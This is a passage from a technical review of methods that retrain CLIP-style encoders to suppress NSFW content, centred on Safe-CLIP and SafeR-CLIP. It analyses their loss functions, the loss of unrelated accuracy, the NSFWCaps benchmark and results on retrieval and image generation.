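Average accuracy fell by 22.1 points. Safe-only fine-tuning, which uses only ordinary photographs and captions, accounts for 7.0 of these points, and the other 15.1 appeared only with redirection. On Flowers102, accuracy fell by 34.1 points, and just over half of that loss (17.2 points) appeared without redirection.

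This split comes from comparing training conditions, so it doesn't prove that there are two separate causes. The Safe-CLIP run adds redirection losses, but it also processes machine-made images and captions that the control never receives. Redirection might also worsen the damage from the safe data, in which case the two parts don't add up to the total. A run with redirection and no preservation losses would help, but the comparison doesn't include one. Yousaf and colleagues also used a single random seed, so we don't know how much the results vary by chance, and five of the eleven datasets are versions of ImageNet, which therefore heavily influences the average.

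Still, a captioning test gave the same ordering. Yousaf and colleagues put each image encoder into LLaVA and scored its captions for pictures of objects outside COCO. The BLEU-4 score, which measures overlap with human captions, was 15.9 with the original encoder, 15.0 after safe-only fine-tuning and 13.9 with Safe-CLIP. Safe-CLIP training also lowered the average accuracy of SigLIP, a newer encoder of the same general type, from 83.8% to 71.3%.

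Poppi and colleagues found a smaller loss when they tested Safe-CLIP on six datasets for the ShieldCLIP paper. The scores averaged 80.2% for CLIP and 73.4% for Safe-CLIP. Accuracy dropped from 88.1% to 74.8% on Food-101, which has images of 101 dishes, but rose slightly on CIFAR-100, which has broad classes and tiny images. Safe-CLIP seems to have lost the most accuracy on fine distinctions, as one would expect if its training data rarely included them.

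### A narrow set of scenes

Both preservation losses use only COCO's everyday scenes. People describing a garden for COCO usually write "flowers" without naming the species, so telling the scenes apart requires a good knowledge of kitchens, buses and people with umbrellas but very little knowledge of plant species.

*CLIP-FMoE* (2026) reports much the same pattern in work unrelated to safety. Ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP ViT-L/14 on ShareGPT4V, a set of long image descriptions, raised COCO retrieval from 36.5% to 46.6% and improved retrieval on six other collections. But average zero-shot accuracy fell by nearly 4 points, and it fell most on fine-grained datasets such as one of aircraft models. Training CLIP on a limited set of captions therefore commonly improves retrieval while worsening classification, and the 7.0-point loss in the control looks like an instance of this.

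### Shared weights

Redirection is meant to move unsafe inputs only. To see why it moves safe ones too, take a single layer that multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. Suppose the redirection loss has gradient $g$ with respect to the layer's output for an unsafe input $x^\star$. One step of training with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by

$$\Delta W=-\eta\, g\,(x^\star)^{\top}$$

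and the layer's output for a safe input $x$ then changes by

$$\Delta W\,x=-\eta\,(x^\star\cdot x)\,g$$

The safe output moves along the same line as the unsafe one, by an amount that depends on how much the two inputs overlap. If both inputs have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.7 at this layer, the safe output moves 70% as far as the unsafe one. An unsafe photograph of a person in a kitchen overlaps a lot with a harmless one, so the step shifts the outputs for both.

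LoRA does not remove this effect. On the first training step, the effect depends on the overlap between $Ax^\star$ and $Ax$, the two inputs after the matrix $A$ has compressed each to 16 numbers.

The preservation losses counter this effect on the safe training data, but even there training can damage the encoder while the loss stays low, because the cosine term measures only how far each embedding has turned from its old position, not how close it is to its neighbours. Suppose the embeddings of two class names have a similarity of 0.90, an angle of about 26 degrees. If each turned 13 degrees towards the other, they would coincide and the encoder could no longer tell the classes apart, even though each embedding would still have a similarity of 0.97 to its old position.

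Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found damage of this kind in text encoders that other researchers had retrained to make image generators safer. They measured the spread of the embeddings $z_1,\dots,z_B$ of harmless prompts around their mean $\bar z$:

$$S=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\lVert z_i-\bar z\rVert^2$$

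Safety training reduced the spread of the prompts and changed which ones were nearest to each other. The generator's loss of ability showed in its scores on TIFA, a test that uses questions about a generated image to check whether it has the objects, colours and numbers in the prompt. The original generator scored 76.3. DES kept 80% of the spread and scored 71.6, while Adv-Unlearn kept 72% and scored 63.1. Within DES, subjects whose prompts lost more spread also had larger drops in TIFA score. Prompts about food, for example, kept only 68% of their spread, and their score fell by 13%.

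These are correlations, but the researchers also tested this directly by adding two terms to the DES training loss. One penalises any reduction in spread, and the other preserves the similarities between neighbouring prompts. The TIFA score rose to 75.4, close to the original. This is fairly good evidence that the arrangement of the embeddings matters, at least for image generation. It does not show how much of the 15.1-point drop in CLIP's classification has the same cause.

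### Good answers that count as wrong

Shared weights would spread the effects of any redirection loss. Safe-CLIP's contrastive redirection loss can also push an unsafe input away from a good safe match, as with the street photograph in the airplane example. Yousaf and colleagues illustrate this with the unsafe caption "A deadly looking gun on a table next to a child", which ViSU pairs with a safe caption about a cake on a table next to fruit. Another safe caption in the dataset, about a child sitting at a table with food, would be a much better replacement.

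A batch of three is enough to show what happens. Let $u$ be the embedding of the unsafe image of the gun, and let $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ be the frozen embeddings of three safe captions, of which $s_1$ is the assigned one. All have length 1, so the cosine similarities are $c_j=u\cdot s_j$. The image's share of the loss is

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{c_1/\tau}}{e^{c_1/\tau}+e^{c_2/\tau}+e^{c_3/\tau}}=-\frac{c_1}{\tau}+\log\left(e^{c_1/\tau}+e^{c_2/\tau}+e^{c_3/\tau}\right)$$

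Write $p_j$ for the probability that the softmax fraction gives to caption $j$. Differentiating with respect to each similarity gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial c_1}=-\frac{1-p_1}{\tau},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial c_2}=\frac{p_2}{\tau},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial c_3}=\frac{p_3}{\tau}$$

The probabilities sum to 1, so $1-p_1=p_2+p_3$. Gradient descent therefore pushes $u$ in the direction

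$$-\nabla_u L=\frac{1}{\tau}\left[\,p_2\,(s_1-s_2)+p_3\,(s_1-s_3)\right]$$

apart from any component that would only change the length of $u$. Each bracket is a push towards the assigned caption and away from one of the others, and its strength depends on how well that other caption fits. The similarities in the table are invented, with $\tau=0.01$. A negative derivative means that training raises the similarity, and a positive one means that training lowers it.

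| Safe caption | Similarity to the gun image | Probability | Derivative of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake on a table next to fruit (assigned) | 0.19 | 4.7% | −95.3 |
| Child at a table with food | 0.22 | 95.3% | +95.3 |
| Train at a station | 0.10 | under 0.1% | under +0.001 |

The loss has almost no effect on the train caption but strongly penalizes the caption about the child at the table, which is the best safe description available. This penalty weakens only once the cake caption scores clearly higher.

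The caption embeddings are frozen, so this step moves the gun image's embedding but not that of the caption about the child. The update can harm ordinary knowledge because the same weights encode every image. A harmless photograph of a child at a table shares features with the gun image, so its embedding also tends to move away from that of its own caption. The gradient shows that this pressure exists, but its total effect depends on how often a batch contains a close alternative and how well the preservation losses counteract it.

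### Targets that are far away

Many of ViSU's pairs match even less well than the gun and the cake. Using another encoder, JINA-CLIP, Yousaf and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (about 52 degrees) between ViSU's safe and unsafe captions. The average was 0.81 (about 36 degrees) for NSFWCaps, a test set they built to have closely matched pairs. Training has to change the weights more to reach a more distant target.

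Poor matching also gives similar unsafe captions conflicting targets. ViSU pairs a caption about a man stealing from a cash register with a safe caption about a snowboarder. It pairs a caption about robbers breaking into a house with one about baseball players on grass, and a caption about women stealing from a store with one about couples walking in the rain. CLIP presumably places the three theft captions fairly close together. Redirection has to move them toward three very different safe captions, so the encoder has to use incidental details that distinguish them, and those details also occur in harmless captions.

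Yousaf and colleagues provide the best evidence on these last two mechanisms by changing Safe-CLIP one step at a time. Using a single unsafe caption as the wrong answer, instead of the other captions in the batch, raised average zero-shot accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4%. Choosing the closest safe caption as the target then raised it to 58.6%, and starting training with the easiest pairs raised it to 60.2%. Together, the three changes recovered 8.0 of the 15.1 points between Safe-CLIP and the safe-only control.

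The individual steps are harder to interpret. As written in the paper, the replacement loss has no temperature, so its gradient with respect to each similarity is always below 1, compared with 95 in the example above. The first gain may therefore come partly from weaker redirection relative to the preservation losses. Even after all three changes, 7.1 points remain unexplained. Shared weights would account for a remainder like this, and training on synthetic images might too.

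### What works against forgetting elsewhere

Catastrophic forgetting has been a research topic since at least 1989, so many remedies exist. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) lists four main kinds: replaying some of the earlier data, confining changes to small added modules such as LoRA, penalising drift from the old model, and merging the old and new models afterwards. Its experiments concern the reverse problem, in which ordinary fine-tuning erodes a language model's safety training. A fifth remedy is to train more gently.

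*Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (Xia, 2026) tested several of these on a smaller CLIP model. One experiment trained the image encoder to classify land use from 1,600 satellite images, then measured how much of the model's original zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100 remained. When all the weights could change, the model kept 55.0% of that accuracy at the lowest learning rate but only 3.7% at the highest. The table compares remedies on the satellite task. Its last two rows come from a separate set of repeated runs.

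| Training | Accuracy on satellite images | CIFAR-100 accuracy retained |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 97.2% | 41.2% |
| LoRA | 95.2% | 86.4% |
| All weights, repeated runs | not given | 43.9% |
| The same runs, averaged equally with the old weights | 94.5% | 90.8% |

LoRA and averaging both preserved most of the old ability with a small loss on the new task. LoRA did not protect Safe-CLIP, and one likely reason is that Safe-CLIP was trained for much longer. Xia's runs took about 300 steps, while Safe-CLIP's nine passes through ViSU in batches of 48 take about 30,000. Safe-CLIP's training also changes the text encoder, which Xia left frozen, and is designed to move the embeddings of inputs that resemble the ones it should leave unchanged.

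Xia's results also suggest that the size of the change in a network's weights does not always show how much it has forgotten. In one comparison, training only the last block of the network changed the weights more than a milder run on the whole network did, yet it retained 83.8% of the old accuracy, compared with 22.3% for the whole-network run. This bears on a hypothesis from Yousaf and colleagues, who found that Safe-CLIP's weights ended up further from the original than those of their own method, and suggested that this helps to explain the difference in accuracy. In Xia's experiments, CKA, which compares how two networks arrange the same images relative to one another, predicted forgetting better than the size of the weight change did. Measured on a few hundred unlabelled images after the first of six passes, it ranked 48 runs by their eventual forgetting almost perfectly (a rank correlation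 of 0.96). These results are correlational and cover one family of models, but checking CKA during safety training would take little compute.

The strongest evidence for gentler training comes from language models. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue that supervised fine-tuning has a worse reputation for forgetting than it deserves, because researchers usually choose the settings that score best on the new task. In one experiment, they taught a 7-billion-parameter model to use software tools. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, the model scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but kept 9.27 points that it would otherwise have lost on a broad set of older abilities. They recommend choosing settings that either maximize the sum of the gain on the new task and the change in old abilities, or give the largest gain while keeping forgetting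 below a fixed limit.

This affects how to interpret the 52.2%. Yousaf and colleagues trained every method with the same settings, whereas the original Safe-CLIP used a learning rate ten times higher and batches of 128. Joshi and colleagues show that a method's apparent forgetting can depend heavily on settings that were never tuned for retention. Nobody has shown how much accuracy Safe-CLIP would keep if its settings were chosen to preserve accuracy. However, redirection must overturn associations that CLIP already has, which a language model learning to use tools doesn't need to do, so gentle training might also preserve the associations that redirection is meant to overturn.

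*On the Effectiveness of Adaptation Strategies for VLM-Based Federated Learning* (2026) found severe forgetting on ImageNet after training CLIP on satellite images. Averaging the old and new weights recovered some of the old skills but lost some of the new one, and it worked well only after fairly long training. An encoder's weights from before safety training contain both its knowledge of flowers and its unsafe associations, so averaging might bring back both.

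### Which data to replay

Replay has a mixed record, and the results depend on what the model replays. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), a small network learned four tasks in sequence, such as adding and sorting numbers. Adding a loss on examples of earlier tasks that the network had generated itself eliminated the forgetting, with no stored data. However, *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that after CLIP models learned the classes of CIFAR-100 in stages, those trained with replay had lost more zero-shot ability than those trained without it. The paper suggests that replay led the models to overfit the new tasks. Replaying CIFAR-100 examples also does little to preserve knowledge that the dataset doesn't cover.

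*Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models* (2025) gives a similar warning about removing chosen content from CLIP. Fine-tuning on examples meant to protect other knowledge can cause further forgetting if those examples are few and unlike the original training data. The method therefore adjusts the images so that their internal statistics resemble those of the original data, and averages the new weights with the old.

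In *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test on larger vision-language models. Training a 7-billion-parameter model only on reasoning problems lowered its performance on a perception task by 7%. When they mixed in general data and, during training, gave less weight to objectives that had stopped improving, the model did about 2% better than the original. They also point out that a penalty on drift protects broad knowledge only to the extent that the data used to compute the penalty covers it. Safe-CLIP's preservation losses have the same limitation.

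Measured against this list, NSFW removal from CLIP has used some remedies and left others alone.

| Remedy | Use in Safe-CLIP, SafeR-CLIP and ShieldCLIP |
|---|---|
| Low-rank updates | All three, with a rank of 16 |
| Penalty on drift from the frozen model | All three, computed on their own training data |
| Replay of safe images and captions | COCO in all three; ShieldCLIP adds 30,000 pairs from Flickr30k |
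| Replay of broad web data | None |
| Averaging old and new weights | None |
| Settings chosen to protect unrelated abilities | None reported |

Poppi and colleagues varied the balance between preservation and redirection in ShieldCLIP. A setting that favoured preservation lowered the FID of ordinary generated images from 17.8 to 15.1, but the share of unsafe captions that retrieved an unsafe image rose from 3.5% to 18.9%. A heavier preservation penalty on the same data thus improves image quality but makes the model less safe. They also stopped training when retrieval recall stopped improving, although recall is a poor indicator of how much the model has forgotten.

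The most obvious gap seems to be the lack of broader training data. The cosine preservation loss needs no captions or class labels for images, because the frozen encoder supplies the target. Developers could therefore compute it on any harmless images, such as flowers, cars and X-rays. Broader data should help preserve knowledge unrelated to the unsafe material, but it would not resolve the conflict where safe and unsafe images closely resemble each other.

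### Telling forgetting from removal

Safety training can lower accuracy by design. ImageNet's classes include "revolver" and "assault rifle", and weapons are one of the twenty categories that Safe-CLIP is meant to suppress. If the encoder stops recognising a revolver, the training has arguably worked, although some uses, such as scanning parcels at customs, require that recognition. Average ImageNet accuracy counts this error the same as confusing two breeds of dog. Flowers102 is a better example because none of its classes is unsafe, so the whole 34.1-point loss is forgetting.

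A more informative test would report results separately for three groups: the content to be removed, harmless things that resemble it, and unrelated things. Kitchen knives, swimwear and surgical photographs belong in the second group. Successful removal should lower recognition in the first group and leave the third unchanged. Losses in the second group would show how much the removal also affects harmless, similar content, and the model's users would have to decide how much loss to accept.

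The test should also check whether the model preserves the harmless parts of an unsafe input. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes this gap in evaluations of image generators. Researchers usually measure quality on harmless prompts and safety on unsafe ones, so a generator that produces an unrecognisable smear for every unsafe prompt gets a perfect safety score because the detector has nothing to flag. The equivalent test for an encoder would be to give it a caption about a stabbing in a kitchen and check that it still finds kitchens, since Safe-CLIP's own definition of its goal calls for removing only the stabbing.

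None of this explains why CLIP loses unrelated knowledge. To find out, researchers could run a control experiment that trains CLIP in the same way for the same number of steps, but redirects something harmless, such as umbrellas, to equally distant targets. If accuracy on flowers fell just as far, the cause would be the redirection procedure, regardless of the content it removes. If accuracy fell much less, researchers would have reason to examine the unsafe data itself more closely.

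## SafeR-CLIP: choosing the nearest safe target

SafeR-CLIP (Yousaf et al., AAAI 2026) keeps most of Safe-CLIP's design. It trains on ViSU with LoRA, uses the same preservation losses and still redirects unsafe inputs to safe ones. It changes which safe target each unsafe input gets, what training pushes that input away from, and the order of the training pairs.

With all three changes, SafeR-CLIP's average zero-shot accuracy is 60.2%, still 14.1 points below the original CLIP. It recovers a little over a third of the lost accuracy.

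### One unsafe scene, several safe versions

There is usually more than one way to make an unsafe scene harmless. In the example of the gun on a table next to a child, a plate of food or a pile of toys could replace the gun. Safe-CLIP trains only towards the cake caption, which omits both the gun and the child.

The cake caption is a poor match for the gun caption. Yousaf and colleagues report a cosine similarity of 0.46 between them, an angle of about 63 degrees. Three other safe captions in the dataset, all about a child at a table, are closer to the gun caption, with similarities between 0.65 and 0.67. These three scores are nearly equal, which supports the claim that no single target is the right one. But even the closest caption is about 48 degrees from the gun caption, so training still has to move the unsafe caption's embedding a long way.

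ViSU's mismatched pairs distort testing as well as training. The caption about a man robbing a cash register has a snowboarder as its safe partner, so if a model returns a photograph of a shopper at a till, the test counts it as a failure, even though most people would consider the shopper a better match.

### A loss with one wrong answer

Besides penalising good safe alternatives, Safe-CLIP's contrastive redirection loss does not include the unsafe caption among its wrong answers. The loss compares the gun image only with safe captions, so it can be low while the image still matches the gun caption better than any of them.

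SafeR-CLIP does the opposite. Its relative loss has a single wrong answer, the unsafe caption, and leaves out the other safe captions. For an unsafe image $v^\star$ with unsafe caption $t^\star$ and safe target $t$, let

$$s_{\text{unsafe}}=\cos\big(V(v^\star),T_0(t^\star)\big),\qquad s_{\text{safe}}=\cos\big(V(v^\star),T_0(t)\big)$$

The image's share of the loss is then

$$\ell=\log\left(1+e^{\,s_{\text{unsafe}}-s_{\text{safe}}}\right)$$

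A matching term for the text encoder compares the unsafe caption with the unsafe and safe images. The formula is the ordinary contrastive loss with two candidates and a temperature of 1. Its derivative with respect to $s_{\text{unsafe}}$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_{\text{unsafe}}}=\frac{e^{\,s_{\text{unsafe}}-s_{\text{safe}}}}{1+e^{\,s_{\text{unsafe}}-s_{\text{safe}}}}$$

The derivative with respect to $s_{\text{safe}}$ has the same size but the opposite sign, so training pushes one similarity down and the other up equally strongly. The similarities in this table are invented.

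| Stage | Similarity to unsafe caption | Similarity to safe caption | Loss | Size of the derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.771 | 0.537 |
| Tie | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| After training | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.607 | 0.455 |

The loss falls only from 0.771 to 0.607 when the image switches from matching the unsafe caption to matching the safe one, and its push is nearly as strong after the switch as before. Safe-CLIP's loss, with its low temperature, pushes much harder at first but almost stops after the switch.

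It also matters what the two captions have in common. Let $u$ be the image's embedding, and let $b^\star$ and $b$ be the frozen embeddings of the unsafe and safe captions, all of length 1. The loss depends on $u$ only through

$$s_{\text{unsafe}}-s_{\text{safe}}=u\cdot(b^\star-b)$$

Anything the two captions share largely cancels in the subtraction. If the safe caption describes a child at a table with food, the child and the table mostly cancel, and training pushes the image away from the gun and towards the food. If the safe caption describes the cake, the child remains in the difference, and training pushes the image away from the child too. This is a simplification, because embeddings do not split neatly into words, but it gives a reason to expect the relative loss to do less harm when the target is close.

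The relative loss is not enough on its own, however, because it would align $u$ with $b-b^\star$ rather than with the safe caption. For two captions with a similarity of 0.67, that direction has a similarity of 0.41 to the safe caption and −0.41 to the unsafe one. SafeR-CLIP therefore keeps Safe-CLIP's cosine redirection loss, which pulls an unsafe image's embedding towards that of a safe photograph.

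### Picking the closest caption

The second change replaces ViSU's assigned target. For each unsafe caption $t_i^\star$, SafeR-CLIP searches all the safe captions in the dataset and takes the one that the frozen text encoder places closest:

$$\hat t_i=t_{j^*},\qquad j^*=\arg\max_j\ \cos\big(T_0(t_i^\star),T_0(t_j)\big)$$

The photograph paired with $\hat t_i$ becomes the image target $\hat v_i$. For the gun caption, the search returns "A kid sitting at a table with some food". The search uses a frozen encoder, so the targets never change and it only needs to run once, before training.

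The new targets enter both redirection losses. In the notation used for Safe-CLIP, the cosine redirection loss becomes

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\cos\big(T(t_i^\star),T_0(\hat t_i)\big)+\cos\big(V(v_i^\star),V_0(\hat v_i)\big)\Big]$$

and $\hat t_i$ and $\hat v_i$ likewise take the place of the assigned safe caption and photograph in the relative loss. The full objective adds these to Safe-CLIP's preservation losses.

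SafeR-CLIP differs from Safe-CLIP less than the diagnosis might suggest, because it also forces each unsafe scene towards a single safe version. It chooses a better target and no longer trains the model to push the scene away from other safe versions, but it doesn't use those versions to redirect the scene.

The search also compares only captions. If the image generator left out the gun mentioned in a caption and drew an ordinary table, SafeR-CLIP would still treat the picture as unsafe and move it. Similar captions about theft can now have similar targets, which removes some of the conflict between ViSU's targets. But the rule still allows many unsafe captions to share a target, so quite different unsafe scenes may be assigned the same safe caption if the dataset has nothing closer.

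### Easy pairs first

The third change is a training schedule. Yousaf and colleagues sort the pairs into easy, medium and hard by the cosine similarity between the unsafe and safe captions. A pair is easy if its captions are already close, because the encoder then has to move the unsafe caption less. The first pass through the data uses only easy pairs, the second adds the medium ones, and the remaining seven use all the pairs.

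The schedule is meant to avoid large, abrupt changes early in training, but it also cuts the number of passes over hard pairs from nine to seven. Any improvement could come from the order, from the fewer passes over hard pairs, or from both. A run with seven passes over all the pairs in random order would help separate the two effects.

### What each change contributed

The researchers added the changes one at a time. The table gives R@1 on the ViSU test set and average zero-shot accuracy, all in per cent.

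| Training | Safe caption to photograph | Unsafe caption to safe photograph | Unsafe image to safe caption | Zero-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-CLIP | 49.1 | 14.5 | 23.8 | 52.2 |
| Relative loss added | 52.0 | 28.0 | 22.1 | 56.4 |
| Closest target added | 52.0 | 27.9 | 25.0 | 58.6 |
| Easy pairs first (SafeR-CLIP) | 52.0 | 27.9 | 24.6 | 60.2 |

The relative loss accounts for 4.2 of the 8.0 points of accuracy and for the whole improvement on unsafe captions, even though that run still used ViSU's mismatched targets. This fits the flaw described above. Safe-CLIP's contrastive loss never trains the encoder to rank the unsafe image below the safe one, and the test pool contains both.

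Choosing the closest target, the idea behind the name "proximity-aware" alignment, added only 2.2 points of accuracy. It made no difference to results for unsafe captions on ViSU. The ViSU test may understate the benefit, because it counts only the originally assigned photograph as correct. If an encoder has learned to match the gun caption to a photograph of a child at a table, the test counts that match as wrong.

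The schedule added the last 1.6 points, which could partly be chance in a single run.

On Flowers102, where all the lost accuracy comes from forgetting, SafeR-CLIP scored 52.3%, 8.7 points above Safe-CLIP but 25.4 points below the original CLIP.

Yousaf and colleagues also measured how far the weights moved during training. They took the distance between the new and original weights as a fraction of the size of the original ones:

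$$\frac{\lVert W-W_0\rVert_2}{\lVert W_0\rVert_2}$$

SafeR-CLIP's weights stayed closer to the original weights than Safe-CLIP's did in both encoders. The researchers see this as a key reason for its better accuracy. Even if they are right, this is weak evidence that the choice of targets in particular helped, because the relative loss's small gradients should move the weights less even with ViSU's original pairs. The paper compares only the complete methods, not intermediate versions.

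### One target or several

If several safe versions are acceptable, their average might be a better target than any one of them. The researchers tested this by averaging the embeddings of the two or three closest safe items. They also tried using the closest target only in the relative loss and keeping ViSU's assigned target in the cosine loss.

| Target | Unsafe caption to safe photograph | Unsafe image to safe caption | Zero-shot accuracy |
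|---|---|---|---|
| Closest (SafeR-CLIP) | 27.9 | 24.6 | 60.2 |
| Average of the two closest | 26.6 | 21.6 | 59.6 |
| Average of the three closest | 25.5 | 19.4 | 59.9 |
| Closest in the relative loss only | 28.2 | 18.7 | 58.2 |

Averaging several embeddings barely affected accuracy but made redirection worse, especially for images. Yousaf and colleagues attribute the decline to matches becoming less precise as the list gets longer. The average also doesn't represent any particular scene, which could matter in a test that requires one particular caption.

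The mixed version did worst on unsafe images. Its two losses pull the gun image towards different targets, one towards the caption about the child and the other towards the photograph of the cake. The drop from 24.6% to 18.7% suggests that consistent targets matter at least as much as close ones.

The researchers also tried matching with JINA-CLIP instead of CLIP's own text encoder. Accuracy was 59.0%, which is 1.2 points lower than with CLIP. They think CLIP works better because it is also the encoder they are fine-tuning. Since the difference is small, the method does not seem to depend heavily on which encoder is used for matching.

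### NSFWCaps

Because ViSU's mismatched pairs also make it a noisy test, Yousaf and colleagues built NSFWCaps. They started from the validation images and captions of NoCaps, which was designed to include many objects missing from COCO. They instructed the language model LLaMA-3-70B to write an unsafe version of each caption, changing only the details that affect safety. They then used an image generator tuned for NSFW content to create an image from each unsafe caption.

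The examples are much tidier than ViSU's. One adds a handgun next to the vase in "A vase filled with white flowers sits on top of a table." In another, the jacuzzi a man is relaxing in is filled with blood, and in a third, a white ship in port has been bombed and is on fire.

This process produced about 4,500 pairs. The team used NudeNet and Q16 to check that the generated images looked unsafe. They then measured the JINA-CLIP similarity between each safe caption and its unsafe version, and kept the closest pairs in each of the twenty categories. The final set has 1,000 quadruplets. The team plans to release the unsafe captions for research but not the unsafe images.

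SafeR-CLIP's lead over Safe-CLIP is far larger on NSFWCaps than on ViSU. The figures are R@1 in per cent.

| Model | Safe caption to photograph | Safe photograph to caption | Unsafe caption to safe photograph | Unsafe image to safe caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 69.6 | 73.4 | 3.8 | 7.9 |
| Safe-only fine-tuning | 78.9 | 79.1 | 4.6 | 13.1 |
| Safe-CLIP | 76.6 | 76.7 | 35.4 | 47.1 |
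| SafeR-CLIP | 81.8 | 78.1 | 79.5 | 72.3 |

For unsafe captions, R@1 rose from 35.4% to 79.5%. SafeR-CLIP finds the right photograph for the unsafe caption almost as often as for the safe one (81.8%), so adding a handgun or a bag of cocaine to a caption hardly changes the result. This is close to Safe-CLIP's original goal.

The test arguably favours the method. SafeR-CLIP is based on the assumption that the right target for an unsafe input is the nearest safe one, and the team kept only pairs in which the safe caption was near the unsafe one. If the team had kept the least similar pairs instead, a method that looks for the nearest safe caption would often have chosen a different caption from the official answer. NSFWCaps therefore cannot show that the nearest safe caption is the right target, because its official answers were selected for being near.

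The objection is weaker against the selection of pairs itself. An ideal cleaning function would remove the handgun and leave the vase, flowers and table, so the cleaned caption should be close to the unsafe one. A test of redirection needs pairs like these, and ViSU's pairing of a robber with a snowboarder is no more neutral. The team also selected the pairs with JINA-CLIP, while SafeR-CLIP chooses its training targets with CLIP, though the two encoders presumably agree about most captions that differ by a few words.

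ViSU is biased toward Safe-CLIP instead, because Safe-CLIP trains on the same kind of assigned pairs that the test counts as correct, while SafeR-CLIP trains on different ones. SafeR-CLIP still did much better with unsafe captions, at 27.9% against 14.5%, so its advantage for captions holds on a test that was not built for the method. With unsafe images, it scored 24.6% against 23.8%, so most of its 25.2-point lead on NSFWCaps disappears on ViSU.

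The size of the jump is harder to interpret because NSFWCaps has a smaller pool than ViSU as well as closer pairs. The original CLIP finds the photograph for a safe caption 69.6% of the time on NSFWCaps but only 36.8% on ViSU. The best way to measure the effect of the selection would be to sort the candidates that passed the image check by caption similarity and report scores for each similarity range. If SafeR-CLIP led by 44 points among the closest pairs and by much less among the rest, most of the headline figure would reflect the choice of pairs.

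### Real images and generated ones

A test on real unsafe images avoids the problem of pairs, because it checks only whether the top result is unsafe. Yousaf and colleagues ran this test on the three sources of real images from the Safe-CLIP paper. The table gives the percentage of searches whose top result was unsafe.

| Source of unsafe images | Caption to image, Safe-CLIP | Caption to image, SafeR-CLIP | Image to caption, Safe-CLIP | Image to caption, SafeR-CLIP |
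|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 43.1 | 27.0 | 13.0 | 10.7 |
| NSFW web addresses | 41.1 | 37.2 | 21.1 | 18.5 |
| SMID | 26.6 | 16.9 | 14.2 | 3.1 |

SafeR-CLIP did better in all six comparisons, by 2.3 to 16.1 points. The gains are worthwhile, but more than a third of the searches for one pornographic source still returned an unsafe image. The result for image queries is also less certain, because Poppi and colleagues later retested SafeR-CLIP and got unsafe captions for most real unsafe images.

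For image generation, SafeR-CLIP is barely safer than Safe-CLIP. With Stable Diffusion v1.4 on I2P, Yousaf and colleagues measured an average NSFW score of 37.1% for the original text encoder, 16.1% for Safe-CLIP and 16.0% for SafeR-CLIP. On sexual prompts, the scores were 24.6%, 1.6% and 1.4%. If SafeR-CLIP is the better choice for this use, it must be because it does less damage to ordinary pictures.

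The evidence for that is weak. On PartiPrompts, a set of more than 1,600 harmless prompts, the CLIP score was 0.234 with SafeR-CLIP and 0.231 with Safe-CLIP. Without a score for the original encoder, we can't tell how much quality either version lost. Yousaf and colleagues' later work on image generators also describes CLIP score as too coarse to detect many losses of detail.

Adding SafeR-CLIP to Safe Latent Diffusion helped most at Safe Latent Diffusion's weak setting, where it lowered the score from 23.7% to 13.9%. At the strong setting, the average hardly changed (12.1% to 12.0%), but individual categories moved in opposite directions. Sexual content fell from 4.2% to 1.7%, while self-harm rose from 11.2% to 13.0% and illegal activity from 8.4% to 10.8%. Developers who care mainly about sexual content would benefit from the combination, but others might not.

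The team also put each image encoder into LLaVA, had it describe images, and used a language model to classify the descriptions. For NudeNet images, 75.5% of descriptions were NSFW with the original encoder, 31.5% with Safe-CLIP and 25.4% with SafeR-CLIP. On the web-address images, the two safety-trained encoders were practically equal (27.9% and 27.6%). SafeR-CLIP also recovered some ability to describe harmless pictures of unfamiliar objects, with a BLEU-4 score of 14.6 against Safe-CLIP's 13.9. But on SPICE, which compares the objects, attributes and relations in a caption with those in human captions, both scored 14.5, below the original's 15.3.

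### Other encoders and a larger model

Yousaf and colleagues repeated the training on SigLIP-SO400M, a newer encoder originally trained with a different loss from CLIP's. The retrieval scores for this experiment are R@1 on NSFWCaps.

| Model | Unsafe caption to safe photograph | Unsafe image to safe caption | Zero-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SigLIP | 18.1 | 25.4 | 83.8 |
| Safe-CLIP training | 46.7 | 44.7 | 71.3 |
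| SafeR-CLIP training | 72.1 | 56.5 | 76.6 |

As with CLIP, SigLIP lost less accuracy with SafeR-CLIP (7.2 points) than with Safe-CLIP (12.5 points), so SafeR-CLIP's advantage is not limited to one encoder. SigLIP lost less than CLIP under both methods. The experiment has no safe-only control, so it is unclear whether this is because redirection harms SigLIP less or because further training on COCO does.

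The researchers then put the fine-tuned SigLIP encoder into LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a more capable successor to LLaVA.

| Measure | Original | With SafeR-CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| MMBench (general questions about images) | 81.8 | 78.0 |
| MMMU (exam questions from many subjects) | 43.2 | 41.3 |
| POPE (whether an object is really in the image) | 89.1 | 87.7 |
| Unsafe output on NudeNet images | 19.6 | 9.4 |

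Unsafe output fell by about half. The average score on the three general benchmarks fell by about 2.4 points, which the paper reports as a 3.6% relative loss. MMBench lost the most, at 3.8 points. This may be acceptable for a service that receives many sexual images. However, the paper did not test LLaVA-OneVision with a Safe-CLIP encoder, so its results do not show that choosing nearer targets caused the smaller loss. The language model may be better at compensating for an altered encoder, or SigLIP may have been damaged less.

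## HySAC: keeping unsafe content recognisable but separate

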